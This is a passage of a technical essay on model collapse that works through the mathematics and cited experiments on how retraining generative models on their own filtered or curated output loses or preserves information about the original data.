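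Le also saw both directions. A small transformer that wrote letter by letter misspelled most rare words at the first attempt, and its lineage retained 4 percent of them after six generations. OPT-125m, the model from the Wikipedia experiment, retained 59 percent after ten generations, where drift predicted 33 percent. This time no human text entered through the prompts, but every generation restarted from the pretrained weights, and Le thinks those weights probably restored lost words. If so, the retained words are weaker evidence of faithful copying than they seem, because a word that the base model would supply to any lineage adds variety but doesn't help identify the data this lineage started from.

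### A bell curve retrained on its own samples

The same arithmetic governs continuous data. Suppose each generation draws $n$ points from a bell curve with variance $\sigma_k^2$ and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the points most probable. The new centre is the average of the points, and the new variance is their mean squared distance from that average. Since the average sits in the middle of the points, closer to them than the true centre does, the fitted variance comes out slightly too small:

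$$E[\sigma_{k+1}^2 \mid \sigma_k^2] = \left(1-\frac1n\right)\sigma_k^2 .$$

With 100 points per generation, the expected variance is down to 37 percent after 100 generations. Meanwhile the centre wanders. Each generation adds $\sigma_k^2/n$ to the variance of its position, and the expected total after $k$ generations is

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\left(1-\frac1n\right)^j = \sigma_0^2\left[1-\left(1-\frac1n\right)^k\right].$$

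As the curve narrows, its centre moves away from where it started by a corresponding amount. The curve eventually becomes a spike, whose position has the same mean and variance as a single point drawn from the original curve.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when fitting the variance removes the shrinkage on average. The expected squared displacement of the centre is then $k\sigma_0^2/n$, which grows without limit, as in the earlier bell-curve example. But the width still goes to zero in nearly every run, because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and equal percentage losses and gains don't cancel. A 10 percent loss followed by a 10 percent gain leaves 99 percent of the variance.

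*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* isolates this effect by keeping the centre fixed and estimating only the variance, from 100 points per generation, in 10,000 separate runs. The variance fell below a twentieth of its original value in about 10 percent of runs after 100 generations, and in more than 70 percent after 500. By generation 500, however, the largest variance in any run had passed 10,000 times the original, so the average squared error grew very large. That average mostly reflects a few rare runs, and anyone who runs such a loop once should expect the curve to narrow.

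### Where the loop ends up

Without new variation, drift eventually leaves only one type in the corpus. A type's expected share stays constant while its actual share must end at 0 or 1, so the probability that it is the one left equals its original share.

Suppose that 90 percent of the sums in the first school's archive are single-digit and 90 percent of those in the second's are three-digit. With no filter and no new sums, the first lineage ends on a single-digit sum with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Someone who sees only whether the final output's one sum is single-digit or three-digit learns 0.53 bits about which archive it came from, the same as from Ben's note when he copied correctly nine times in ten. They would learn just as much from one sum drawn at random from the original archive. Retraining has reduced the archive to one such random draw, which is then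 preserved indefinitely. This draw is the conserved feature that must exist according to the Telephone Theorem.

Reaching this state takes a very long time. By a standard approximation, a type that starts with half of the corpus takes over or vanishes after about $1.4n$ generations on average, or about 42,000 generations for Le's 30,000-word corpora. No real lineage will run that long, so the practical concern is how much of the tail disappears before then.

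If the corpus were infinite, sampling noise would vanish. Riis proves that the loop then has a continuum of stable distributions, one for every self-consistent set of word-sequence frequencies, so the distribution it settles on depends on where it started. For a trigram model, this implies that the frequencies of three-word sequences last indefinitely. Longer patterns disappear the first time the model is fitted, unless the three-word frequencies imply them. This loss comes from the model's limits, so a larger batch cannot prevent it.

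The outcome changes if the model puts anything in of its own. Nearly all language models give some probability to things they have not seen, a practice called smoothing. Suppose each generation shifts a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of its probability towards a fixed default, in which our rare form has share $\beta$. Then

$$E[\mu_k]-\beta = (1-\varepsilon)^k(\mu_0-\beta).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the difference from the default halves every 69 generations, whatever the batch size. A vanished word can now come back, but at the model's default rate, which does not depend on the source. The lopsided code similarly settled at three-quarters TTT regardless of what the coins had shown.

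Back-off, a related repair common in counting models, is another case of local correction. When a long phrase has vanished from the corpus, the model falls back on a shorter context to choose the next word. Riis points out that this keeps the text fluent but makes it more generic.

### Iterated learning and the learner's prior

Linguists met this second kind of ending before anyone worried about language models. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied a chain of learners who each infer a language from the previous learner's sentences and then produce sentences for the next. Every learner starts with the same prior, a probability for each possible language before hearing anything. After hearing data $d$, the learner updates by Bayes' rule,

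$$P(h\mid d) = \frac{P(d\mid h)P(h)}{P(d)},$$

and picks a language $h$ at random according to these updated probabilities. The proof that such chains end at the prior takes four steps.

1. Suppose that one learner's language happens to follow the prior, $P(h)$.
2. The data from that learner then have probability $P(d)=\sum_h P(d\mid h)P(h)$, which is exactly the denominator in Bayes' rule.
3. The next learner picks language $i$ with probability $\sum_d P(i\mid d)P(d)$. By Bayes' rule this equals $P(i)\sum_d P(d\mid i)$, and since the probabilities of all possible data sum to 1, it is just $P(i)$. So once the languages follow the prior, they continue to.
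4. If every language can eventually lead to every other, and the chain doesn't cycle with a fixed period, a standard theorem on such chains guarantees that it approaches this distribution from any starting point.

Suppose there are two languages, and the first has prior probability 0.75. Speakers use their own language's word 90 percent of the time and the other's 10 percent, and each learner hears one word. A learner taught by a first-language speaker switches with probability 0.107, and one taught by a second-language speaker switches with probability 0.321. The probability that a learner speaks the first language therefore settles at 0.75, the same as the prior, and the first speaker's influence shrinks by a factor of $1-0.107-0.321 = 0.571$ per generation. If each learner hears five words, the factor is 0.963, and the influence halves in about 18 generations instead of just over one.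 The probability still settles at 0.75, so more data slow the convergence but don't change the end point.

Five times the evidence made the influence last about fifteen times as long because the two languages are separate alternatives, like valid code words. A model's word frequencies vary continuously, so they do not get this protection.

The condition in step 4 separates the two endings. Griffiths and Kalish call a language a sink if no learner leaves it. With several sinks, the final language depends on the starting language. An unsmoothed word counter has several sinks, because a counter trained on a corpus containing only one word can produce only that word.

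The theorem needs care when applied to neural networks, because training usually searches for one good fit instead of drawing at random from all the plausible ones. Learners who always choose the most probable language may not converge to the prior. In the one-word example, they would adopt whichever language they heard, and the chain would end up split evenly between the two languages despite the 75 percent prior preference for the first. If speakers used the wrong word 30 percent of the time, the same learners would choose the first language whatever they heard, so the 75 percent preference would become a certainty. It is fair to say that the loop ends up at the model's bias, but that bias is a property of the whole training procedure, and nobody can read it off as a list of prior probabilities. Convergence also takes longer when there is more to learn. An abstract in the *Language Evolution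 and Computation Bibliography* reports a proof that it takes on the order of $d\log d$ generations for a language with $d$ yes-or-no parameters.

In these chains, only the first learner's data can come from outside the chain. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) instead gave every learner a fresh observation of the world, but let it pass on its beliefs only through a channel with a limited number of bits. The learners estimated three probabilities, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With fewer than about 7 bits per link, later generations did worse than the first. Between roughly 7.5 and 10 bits, they often got worse, recovered and then stopped improving. Above 10 bits, they did almost as well as with perfect communication.

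After 20 generations, chains with two or three bits did worse than chains with none. This happened because the low-rate channels gave each learner a confident default belief that all three outcomes were equally likely, which took many observations to overcome. Here, the compression introduced the learner's bias.

Prystawski and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how often the last learner picks the wrong distribution from a list of candidates. The limit depends on the smaller of the total bits the learners passed along and the total bits they obtained about the world. In a closed loop, the total obtained about the world stops growing after the first generation. The data processing inequality gives a simpler limit, since the last learner cannot receive more information than the last link carries. With 1,024 equally likely candidates and a last link of 4 bits, a guess based on the received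 belief alone is wrong at least half the time, no matter how much the earlier generations learned.

### Keeping the original data

The simplest remedy is to keep all the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) used linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation, to compare this with replacing the data each generation. The error grew in proportion to the number of generations when each batch replaced the last, but stayed below a fixed limit when the batches accumulated alongside the original data.

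Estimating an average shows why. Let every batch have $n$ items, and measure error in units of the first model's expected squared error. Under replacement, each new estimate is the old one plus a fresh sampling error of size 1, so after $G$ generations the total is $G$. Under accumulation, the batch made for generation $g$ is only one part in $g$ of the pool. Its sampling error therefore moves the estimate by only $1/g$ of its size, and adds $1/g^2$ to the expected squared error:

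$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots+\frac1{G^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.645.$$

| Training data at generation $g$ | Error added | Total after 100 generations | Total in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest batch, always the same size | $1$ | 100 | no limit |
| Newest batch, $g$ times the first | $1/g$ | 5.2 | no limit |
| Newest batch, $g^{1.1}$ times the first | $1/g^{1.1}$ | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| Newest batch, doubling each time | $1/2^{g-1}$ | 2.0 | 2 |
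| All batches so far, the original included | $1/g^2$ | 1.63 | 1.645 |

The second and last rows use the same amount of training data, yet in the second row the error grows without limit, though only logarithmically, as Gerstgrasser's team also found. An accumulating loop differs because every generation trains on the original archive as well as the outputs of all earlier models. An error in the latest model therefore does not cut its successor off from the source.

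According to Dey and Donoho's *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), the original data's share of the pool falls to $1/G$, but their influence doesn't fall with it, because the later batches are centred on estimates that the original data largely determined. Dey and Donoho extended the bound from linear regression to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression. Their proof is for large batches and assumes that the inputs (the equivalent of prompts) come from a known distribution that the model doesn't have to learn. Neither condition obviously holds for a language model trained on the web.

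In Le's trigram lineages, accumulation necessarily preserved every rare word, because the original text never left the corpus. The model's perplexity on human text still rose by a factor of 1.3 for Darwin and 1.4 for Melville, because copies made up a growing share of the corpus. Reusing the original text also cannot supply information about the world that the first sample lacked, and no total in the table is below 1.

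*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) gives a less comforting result, which is compatible with Gerstgrasser's bound, although people sometimes set the two against each other. When a linear model is trained on a mix of real and poor synthetic data, adding more of both eventually stops reducing the error. The error levels off at a value proportional to the square of the synthetic share, unless that share goes to zero. Gerstgrasser's bound implies only that later generations are not much worse than the first, which can be true even when most of the extra data does not improve the model.

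### Drawing larger batches

A developer who has lost the original data can still slow the drift by making each generation's batch of outputs larger than the last. The middle rows of the table show the effect of this growing redundancy. The sum of the errors, $1/n_1 + 1/n_2 + \cdots$, is finite only if the batches grow fast enough.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* proves that, for a broad class of unbiased estimators, the final estimate stays near the truth if the first sample is large enough and the batch size at generation $g$ grows as $g^{1+s}$, for any $s$ above zero. In simulations with 2,000 generations, the error leveled off when batches grew as $g^{1.1}$ and diverged when they stayed constant. At that growth rate, the hundredth generation needs about 158 times as much data as the first. For the coin line, it was enough for the number of notes to grow with the logarithm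 of the length.

Bias makes the requirement much harder to meet because it shifts every generation in the same direction, whereas random errors partly cancel. If the bias of each fit shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, batches must grow faster than $g^2$, which means more than 10,000 times the first batch by generation 100. If the bias doesn't shrink with $n$ at all, no schedule of batch sizes works, just as larger batches didn't help against the 1 percent shift towards a default. I expect bias to be the main obstacle for neural networks, since both Gilestro and Le measured departures from pure sampling.

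The same paper shows that larger batches also cannot make later models more likely than not to improve on the first. When each generation estimates the centre of a bell curve from the previous generation's output, the probability that a later model is closer to the true centre than the first is at most one half, however the batch size changes across generations. Some runs do improve by chance, but nobody can identify them without access to the original source.

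### Adding fresh data

An accumulating loop still derives all its synthetic data from one fixed batch of real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds newly collected real data in each generation and finds that the loop avoids collapse when the weight on that data is above a threshold. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion for a simple language model, which collapses totally if trained only on synthetic data but can avoid this if each generation includes enough real data.

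Fresh data works because it limits how many times the average word has been copied since a human wrote it. Suppose a tenth of each generation's training text is new human writing and a word-counting model supplies the rest. Some words are then new, some are copies of the previous generation's new words, and so on. The average word has been copied nine times, and further generations don't raise that average.

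Le's trigram lineages show the effect after 12 generations:

| Training text | Rare words kept (Darwin / Melville) | Growth in perplexity (Darwin / Melville) |
|---|---|---|
| All generated | 20% / 18% | 7.7 / 4.1 times |
| 10% fresh | 49% / 47% | 2.8 / 2.1 times |
| 30% fresh | 75% / 73% | 1.6 / 1.4 times |
| 50% fresh | 86% / 87% | 1.3 / 1.2 times |

In the Darwin lineage, the 10 percent of text that was fresh contained only 15 percent of the rare words. The rest of the 49 percent had entered with earlier fresh text and survived as copies, so the lineage benefited from both access to the source and redundancy.

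Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, give a corresponding result for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. They measure the gap between a model and the real data by the $\chi^2$-divergence, which averages the squared relative difference between two distributions. If a share $c$ of the training data is fresh, the training mixture differs from the real data by only $1-c$ times as much as the model does. Squaring gives a factor of $(1-c)^2$ per generation, so an error made $m$ generations ago counts for

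$$(1-c)^{2m}$$

of its original size. With 10 percent fresh data, an error still has 12 percent of its effect after ten generations. With 50 percent, about a millionth remains.

But each generation also adds new errors. If every generation added the same error, the discounted sum would settle at about 5.3 times that error with 10 percent fresh data and 1.3 times with 50 percent. The theorem covers only small errors that shrink fast enough for their total to be finite. For persistent errors, Khelifa and colleagues prove that the gap keeps returning above some positive level, so it cannot shrink to zero. They leave open whether the loop converges to a single distribution.

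How much fresh data a loop needs depends on which kind of noise dominates. In Gilestro's inheritance model, where sampling is the only noise, the number of real samples matters and their share does not. With $m$ real samples per generation and a much larger number of generated ones, variety settles at

$$\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

of its level in the source. One real sample per generation preserves two-thirds of the variety and ten preserve 95 percent, even if the generated batch has a million items, because a larger batch also drifts more slowly.

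These figures, too, mostly describe common items. A fact that occurs on average once in 10,000 samples has only a 63 percent chance of appearing in a set of 10,000 real ones. Whether rare items survive also depends on which topics the real samples cover. When Gilestro used a fixed number of real samples on one topic out of ten, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7 percent when the same number covered all ten.

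The rule about numbers fails once the model has a bias of its own. Return to the model that shifts 1 percent of its probability towards a default in each generation, and let a share $c$ of the data be fresh. The expected share of a form settles between its true value and the default, with weight

$$\frac{c}{c+0.01(1-c)}$$

on the truth. With 10 percent fresh data the weight is 0.92. With 0.1 percent it is 0.09, regardless of how many real samples that 0.1 percent contains. Gilestro's trained networks lean the same way: the image autoencoder needed about 10 percent real data where the pure sampling model needed 5, and a recurrent network continued to improve as the share rose, well past the point where the sampling model had levelled off. A fixed quota of real data can therefore be enough to offset drift and still lose its hold as the generated part of the training set grows.

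## What does a filter change in what is passed on?

Without a filter, the retraining loop loses information through chance and through the model's own bias. A filter adds selection, which discards a damaged word such as HTH instead of correcting it to HHH, as a repairer in the noisy channel would.

### Deleting an error instead of repairing it

Deleting visibly damaged words can work better than repairing them. Consider again the code with two valid words, with noise that alters each letter 2.6 percent of the time. A copyist who repairs damaged words passes on the wrong valid word about once in 500 steps. Another method is to discard any damaged word and copy again from the same source until a valid word comes out. The copyist then passes on the wrong word only if noise alters all three letters at once, which happens in about one accepted copy in 50,000. After 500 steps, the correlation with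 the original is 0.98 with deletion and 0.13 with repair, and deletion requires redoing only about 8 percent of attempts.

This works because the copyist tries the same word again. A simple filtered loop has no retry, so whatever the filter discards is missing from the next training set. In the example of the school whose archive is 90 percent three-digit sums, suppose that every model in the lineage gets 20 percent of three-digit sums wrong and 1 percent of single-digit ones. A corrector with a calculator would change "300 + 500 = 700" to "300 + 500 = 800" and leave the mix of sums alone. A filter with the same calculator deletes a fifth of the three-digit sums in every generation, and the ratio of three-digit to single-digit sums is multiplied by 0.80/0.99 each time. Even if the calculator never makes a mistake, the three-digit share falls from 90 percent to 11 percent after 20 generations.

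A developer can prevent much of this by sampling answers to each prompt until one passes the filter. This keeps the mix of prompts constant, except that prompts the model never answers correctly still drop out.

### Small differences in acceptance compound

Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that generation $k$ produces item $x$, and let $a(x)$ be the chance that the filter accepts it. If batches are very large and each model reproduces its training data exactly, then

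$$p_{k+1}(x) = \frac{p_k(x)\,a(x)}{\sum_y p_k(y)\,a(y)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,a(x)^t .$$

If the filter accepts all valid items equally often and rejects everything else, one round removes the invalid items and a second round changes nothing. The valid items would keep their original proportions in an infinite batch, but real batches are finite, so the proportions still drift. A filter that also rejects valid items at random speeds up the drift. If it keeps 500 of 1,000 items, variety halves in about 350 generations instead of 690.

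If a filter accepts some valid items more often than others, the difference compounds. If two valid writing styles start out equally common and the filter accepts them with probability 0.9 and 0.8, each round multiplies the ratio between them by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. After 20 rounds the ratio is about 10.5, which is a split of 91 percent to 9, and after 40 rounds the split is 99 to 1. Only the ratio of the acceptance rates matters. A stricter filter with rates of 0.09 and 0.08 has the same effect, while one with rates of 0.99 and 0.98 takes about 230 rounds to reach 91 to 9.

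This kind of selection also makes different lineages look alike. Suppose one lineage starts from each school's archive, and the filter accepts single-digit sums at a rate of 0.9 and three-digit sums at 0.8. Filtering multiplies the ratio of single-digit to three-digit sums by the same factor in both lineages, so an observer with unlimited output could always tell them apart. But after 60 rounds, single-digit sums make up 99.99 percent of one lineage's output and 99.2 percent of the other's. A single sum then gives about 0.0035 bits of information about which archive its lineage started from, down from 0.53 bits at the start.

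### A form that has vanished stays out

No filter that judges items one at a time can bring back a form that the model has stopped producing. If $p_k(x) = 0$, then for any acceptance rule

$$p_{k+1}(x) = \frac{0\cdot a(x)}{\sum_y p_k(y)\,a(y)} = 0 .$$

The same holds for a finite batch, where the kept items are a subset of the generated ones. A form missing from the generated batch is therefore missing from the training set. Even a verifier with a complete copy of the original archive could not restore it, because the verifier only accepts or rejects items that were generated.

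A lost form can return by another route, such as smoothing or the pretrained weights from which each generation restarts. The filter can then keep it and even increase its share. But a fixed acceptance rule continues to increase that share after the form has recovered. If the rule accepts a rare style at twice the rate of a common one, the rare style eventually takes over.

### Checking proportions against a reference

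To hold proportions steady, the acceptance rule has to depend on how common each form currently is and how common it ought to be. With both known, a developer can set

$$a_k(x) = \frac{1}{C}\,\frac{p_0(x)}{p_k(x)},$$

where $C$ is the largest value of $p_0(x)/p_k(x)$, so that no acceptance rate exceeds 1. Put into the reweighting formula, this gives $p_{k+1} = p_0$ in one step. For the two styles at 91 and 9 percent, the rule accepts every item in the rarer style and about one in ten of the others, and keeps 18 percent of the batch. For a vanished form the ratio is infinite, and no acceptance rate can help. The check can still report the gap, and the developer can then fetch examples from the original data or prompt the model for them.

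Such a check needs a sample of the original data, and its size depends on the rarest form worth protecting. The sample needs about $3/f$ items to have a 95 percent chance of containing a form with frequency $f$ at least once, and about $100/f$ to measure that frequency to within about 10 percent. For a form that makes up a thousandth of the data, those sizes are 3,000 and 100,000 items. The developer also needs similarly large samples of the model's output. The reference sample has errors, but they don't accumulate if every generation is compared with the same sample. The developer must decide what to count, because a check on topics doesn't protect rare words.

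In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) developed a less demanding scheme that adds reference data to each training set. If reference data makes up a share $c$ of the training set, and a class makes up a share $s$ of the reference data, then that class makes up at least a share $cs$ of the training set, whatever the filter does to the rest. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with simulated users who initially preferred airplanes. They aimed to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8 percent of the output.

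With $c = 0.33$, each of the four classes must make up about 24 percent of the reference data, which leaves very little for the other six. After 20 rounds, the four classes each made up between 8.4 and 11.3 percent. When half of the training set was reference data with equal shares of all ten classes, all four fell below the target. The scheme therefore protects a short list of classes by distorting the reference data, and there is no guarantee for classes not on the list.

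### When users pick their favourites

On the web, people filter generated content by choosing what they like. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures per request, and a dataset called JourneyDB collects the ones that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, started the theory of what happens when models train on such choices repeatedly. In their model, a user sees $K$ candidates and picks candidate $x_i$ with probability

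$$\frac{e^{r(x_i)}}{e^{r(x_1)}+\cdots+e^{r(x_K)}},$$

where the reward $r$ measures how much users like an item. This is the Bradley-Terry rule, extended from pairs to larger sets. One round can multiply an item's share by at most $K$. As $K$ grows, the update approaches the reweighting formula with $e^{r(x)}$ in place of $a(x)$, so that

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)} .$$

This connects repeated curation to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model towards outputs people prefer. RLHF maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. Its ideal solution is proportional to $p_0(x)e^{r(x)/\beta}$, so $t$ rounds of curation have the same effect as one round of RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. Each further round is therefore equivalent to weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model,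 even though nobody computes a reward or sets a penalty.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so it keeps rising until all remaining items have the same reward. If the original model gives any probability to items with the highest reward, the loop converges to the original distribution restricted to those items. The original proportions therefore survive only among items tied for the highest reward. The proof assumes exact training on unlimited samples, so a real loop would lose even those proportions to drift.

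An experiment on CIFAR-10 generated 50,000 images per round and kept 2,500, using a classifier to supply the reward. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the outputs collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. The next reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became steadily more uneven. A developer who filters for "quality" could easily skew a model's outputs in the same way without meaning to.

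Reference data limits the damage in this model too. Suppose users choose between pairs and two-thirds of each training set comes from the original distribution. Every item then keeps at least two-thirds of its original share. No item's share can more than double, because if every share is now at most twice its original value, the next is at most $\tfrac23 + \tfrac13\cdot 2\cdot 2 = 2$ times the original. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general upper bound of this kind for cases where the curated share of the data is below $1/K$. Within these limits, users' choices can still shift the distribution considerably. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to defend the loop against malicious curators in image experiments.

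### Filters in sequence and side by side

Most generated content passes through more than one filter. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which an owner selects the model's training data and the public selects which of its outputs to share. Both select by the Bradley-Terry rule, each with a fixed, continuous reward. The model learns the selected data exactly, and the original data's share of the total shrinks to zero. If the owner and the public have any favourites in common, only those survive. Otherwise, only the owner's favourites that the public likes best survive.

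Their impossibility theorem is about three properties that one might want from such a loop:

- It keeps some of what only the owner likes best and some of what only the public likes best.
- It gives the two equal influence.
- It ends in the same state from any starting distribution that covers all possible content.

Under the theorem, no loop of this kind can have all three properties when the favourites differ. Falahati and colleagues conclude that designers must choose which one to give up. However, their own convergence results rule out the first property in every such case, so giving the owner more influence, or accepting that the starting point matters, would not bring the lost content back.

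The owner's advantage also depends on the paper's idealised update, which sets the next model equal to what the owner selected, before the public chooses. If both filters acted in every round, their acceptance rates would multiply, so their order wouldn't matter. With large pools, the loop would then favour the items with the highest sum of the two rewards.

A test with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, is inconclusive. When preferences about length conflicted, responses settled at around four words. The paper gives the owner's target as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so the result either met the owner's target or was a compromise outside both sides' preferred ranges.

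Filters that work side by side behave quite differently. In Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, the developer draws one of two rewards at random for each pick, so every training set contains choices made under both. Suppose there are only two kinds of item, A and B. One rule gives A twice the weight of B, the other gives B twice the weight of A, and each makes half of the picks from large pools. If A has become very rare, the first rule roughly doubles its share and the second roughly halves it. The average factor is

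$$\tfrac12\left(2+\tfrac12\right) = 1.25,$$

so A grows. By symmetry B also grows when it is rare, and the loop settles at half A and half B from any starting mix that contains both. This little loop has all three of the properties above, so the impossibility theorem cannot apply to repeated curation in general.

Both rules must act within the same generation to protect a rare kind from drift. If the developer uses one rule for a whole generation and the other for the next, the ratio of A to B doubles and then halves, returning to its starting value.

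For the general case, Falahati and colleagues prove that the final mix depends on how much weight each rule gives the other's favourites. If each rule makes half the picks and gives the other's favourites at most a tenth of the weight it gives its own, each group of favourites ends up with a share between 44 and 56 percent. The result also requires that nothing outside these two groups scores well. A compromise item that both rules rate above average would outgrow both groups. In a simulation with two clusters of points, the mixture collapsed to a middle region once the favourites were close together.

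They then ran the CIFAR-10 experiment with several rules, each favouring one class. Converted from entropy into an equivalent number of equally common classes, the results were:

| Rules, each used equally often | Equivalent number of classes in the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 5.4 |

With five rules, about half the variety of the original ten classes remained, so several filters together preserve roughly what at least one of them selects for. The favourites of minority rules also did worse than the idealised theory predicts. When a rule made 30 percent of the picks, its favourite should have stayed at about 30 percent of the output, but the output contained the equivalent of only 1.04 classes. Small pools put these favourites at particular risk, because a pick from $K$ candidates raises a rare kind's share at most $K$-fold. If the other rule almost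 never picks that kind, a rule with 30 percent of the picks needs at least four candidates per pick to keep it from disappearing.

### When tastes or other models change too

All these results assume that the curators' preferences stay fixed. Wei and colleagues let preferences drift towards whatever the model currently produces. Without reference data, any single item can then become a stable end state, in which the model produces only that item and the users have come to like it. An item that starts far enough ahead of the others will reach this state.

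In their experiment, airplanes rose from about 10 percent of the images to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds when users initially preferred airplanes, and cats took over when users initially preferred cats. Both runs began from the same model, so the difference in outcome came from the users' initial preferences, not the training data. The experiment is weak evidence about changing preferences, though, because they moved only 1 percent of the way towards the model's output per round. After 20 rounds, the initial preference still had 82 percent of the weight. A fixed preference would probably have produced much the same collapse, as it did for Ferbach and colleagues.

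With 90 percent reference data, both runs stayed near an even mix of classes. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough reference data leads to a single end state from any starting point. For users who choose as sharply as those in the experiment, the proof requires a synthetic share below one part in ten billion. Even for users who choose almost at random, it allows at most one-sixth. These limits rest on worst-case constants, and the experiment shows that a loop can be stable far outside the proven range.

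*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each train on real data, their own output and the other's output. With enough real data, training converges, and the users' average rating differs from what training on only real data would give by at most an amount proportional to the share of synthetic data. But increasing the share of human-curated data can lower that rating, even when the curated data pushes the model in a direction that users like.

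Their worked example has a text model and an image model. As printed, however, the exchange between the two amplifies some deviations by a factor of about 1.6 per cycle, so the loop would never reach the end state at which the paper evaluates it. Gentler numbers produce the same reversal in a loop that does settle. Let curation push the text model by $+1$ on a trait $u$ that users want and by $-1.5$ on a side trait $v$, and let the image model feed 45 percent of the sum of the two back into each:

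$$u = 0.45(u+v)+1, \qquad v = 0.45(u+v)-1.5 .$$

Adding the equations gives $u+v = -5$, so $u = -1.25$. The side effect of the curation comes back through the other model and outweighs the intended effect. In Zhang's simulations with simple numerical models, curating one model more heavily raised the other's rating when the two were weakly coupled and lowered it when they were strongly coupled.

### Publishing what is typical and publishing what meets a standard

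The reweighting formula treats each item as a unit, but a filter can also affect patterns within a text. In the endless sequence 00110011..., each symbol is followed equally often by 0 and 1, so a model that uses only the previous symbol produces output that looks like coin flips. A model that uses the previous two symbols predicts the sequence perfectly.

In the second theorem of Riis's paper on text ecosystems, writers use a short-window model of the public text but can look several steps ahead before they publish. Looking ahead applies the same kind of reweighting to the probability of the next word. If $p(w\mid c)$ is the model's probability of word $w$ in context $c$, and $a(w\mid c)$ is the chance that a continuation beginning with $w$ will be acceptable, the published probability is proportional to $p(w\mid c)\,a(w\mid c)$.

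The theorem distinguishes two publication policies. Under descriptive publication, writers publish whatever is typical of the current text. The text can remain stable only if the short-window model could have written it without looking ahead, so a pattern like 00110011 cannot last. Under normative publication, writers apply a standard, such as a proof checker or a test of correctness. If the standard requires patterns too long for the model's window, those patterns persist. The result covers soft standards, which make failures less likely, but not hard cut-offs, which can make the published text change abruptly.

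Riis measures the surviving structure as the number of extra bits per block needed to encode the text with the short-window model's predictions. This number is zero for stable text under descriptive publication. With an alphabet of $s$ symbols and blocks that extend $L$ symbols beyond the window, it is at most $L\log_2 s$. For three-symbol blocks of 00110011, it is 1 bit, which is the maximum.

A numerical example used an alphabet of five symbols, a three-symbol window and blocks five symbols long. In every generation, writers who could look ahead supplied 80 percent of the text and the short-window model supplied the rest. After 40 generations, the descriptive run had less than 0.00001 bits of extra structure, while the normative run had settled at 2.57 bits out of a possible 4.64.

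The 2.57 bits measure structure in the target distribution, so they are not evidence that filtering preserves the original text. The normative writers in the example did no filtering. They drew their blocks from that fixed distribution, which Riis had generated at random and independently of the starting text. Only a fifth of each generation came from a model of the previous one, so after ten generations an unbroken chain of copying linked only about one block in ten million to the starting text.

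A real filter could have a similar effect. If 00110011 has decayed into coin flips, a filter that keeps only blocks that fit this pattern will bring it back, because coin flips still produce it now and then. About half of all three-symbol blocks pass, but only one in 262,000 blocks of 20 symbols does, so recovering long patterns this way requires generating many blocks. The filter would produce 00110011 just as reliably if the original text had been 01010101.

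Riis extends the argument to transformers, the networks behind current language models, through a separate theorem, without claiming that they behave like these short-window counting models. Under the theorem, a learner trained to predict the next word approaches the word probabilities of the filtered text, as far as its capacity and training allow. In Riis's comparisons, a counting model and a small neural network moved towards the same probabilities. This supports the claim that later models inherit a filter's effects, but leaves open how much long-range structure a large model would keep.

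Riis also filtered text from a model of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, favouring words that would let the model continue for several more steps without falling back on a shorter context. The output stayed within familiar three-word sequences for longer, but it became more repetitive. Filters that keep only finished work delete failed attempts. This makes a correct proof or a working program easier to imitate, but it also removes the examples from which a later model could learn how to search for one.

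## Can the previous model, acting as the filter, keep its successors faithful?

A developer may have no calculator, users or copy of the original data to filter with, but usually still has the previous model, which can judge the latest model's output. The previous model is one generation closer to the original data, so it may still contain something that its successor has lost.

### The closed-loop argument

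Let $X$ be some fact about the source, such as which of the two schools' archives a lineage started from. Suppose that $M_{k-1}$ filters the output of $M_k$, and that $M_{k+1}$ trains on whatever passes. The argument that this loop cannot gain information about $X$ has five premises:

1. The first model's information about $X$ came from the original data $D$.
2. Each batch depends only on the model that writes it, on prompts unrelated to $X$, and on chance.
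3. The filter's verdicts depend only on the batch, the older model and chance.
4. Training depends only on the kept items, on chance, and on starting weights that come from $M_k$ or are unrelated to $X$.
5. The chance events, such as random sampling and shuffling, are independent of $X$.

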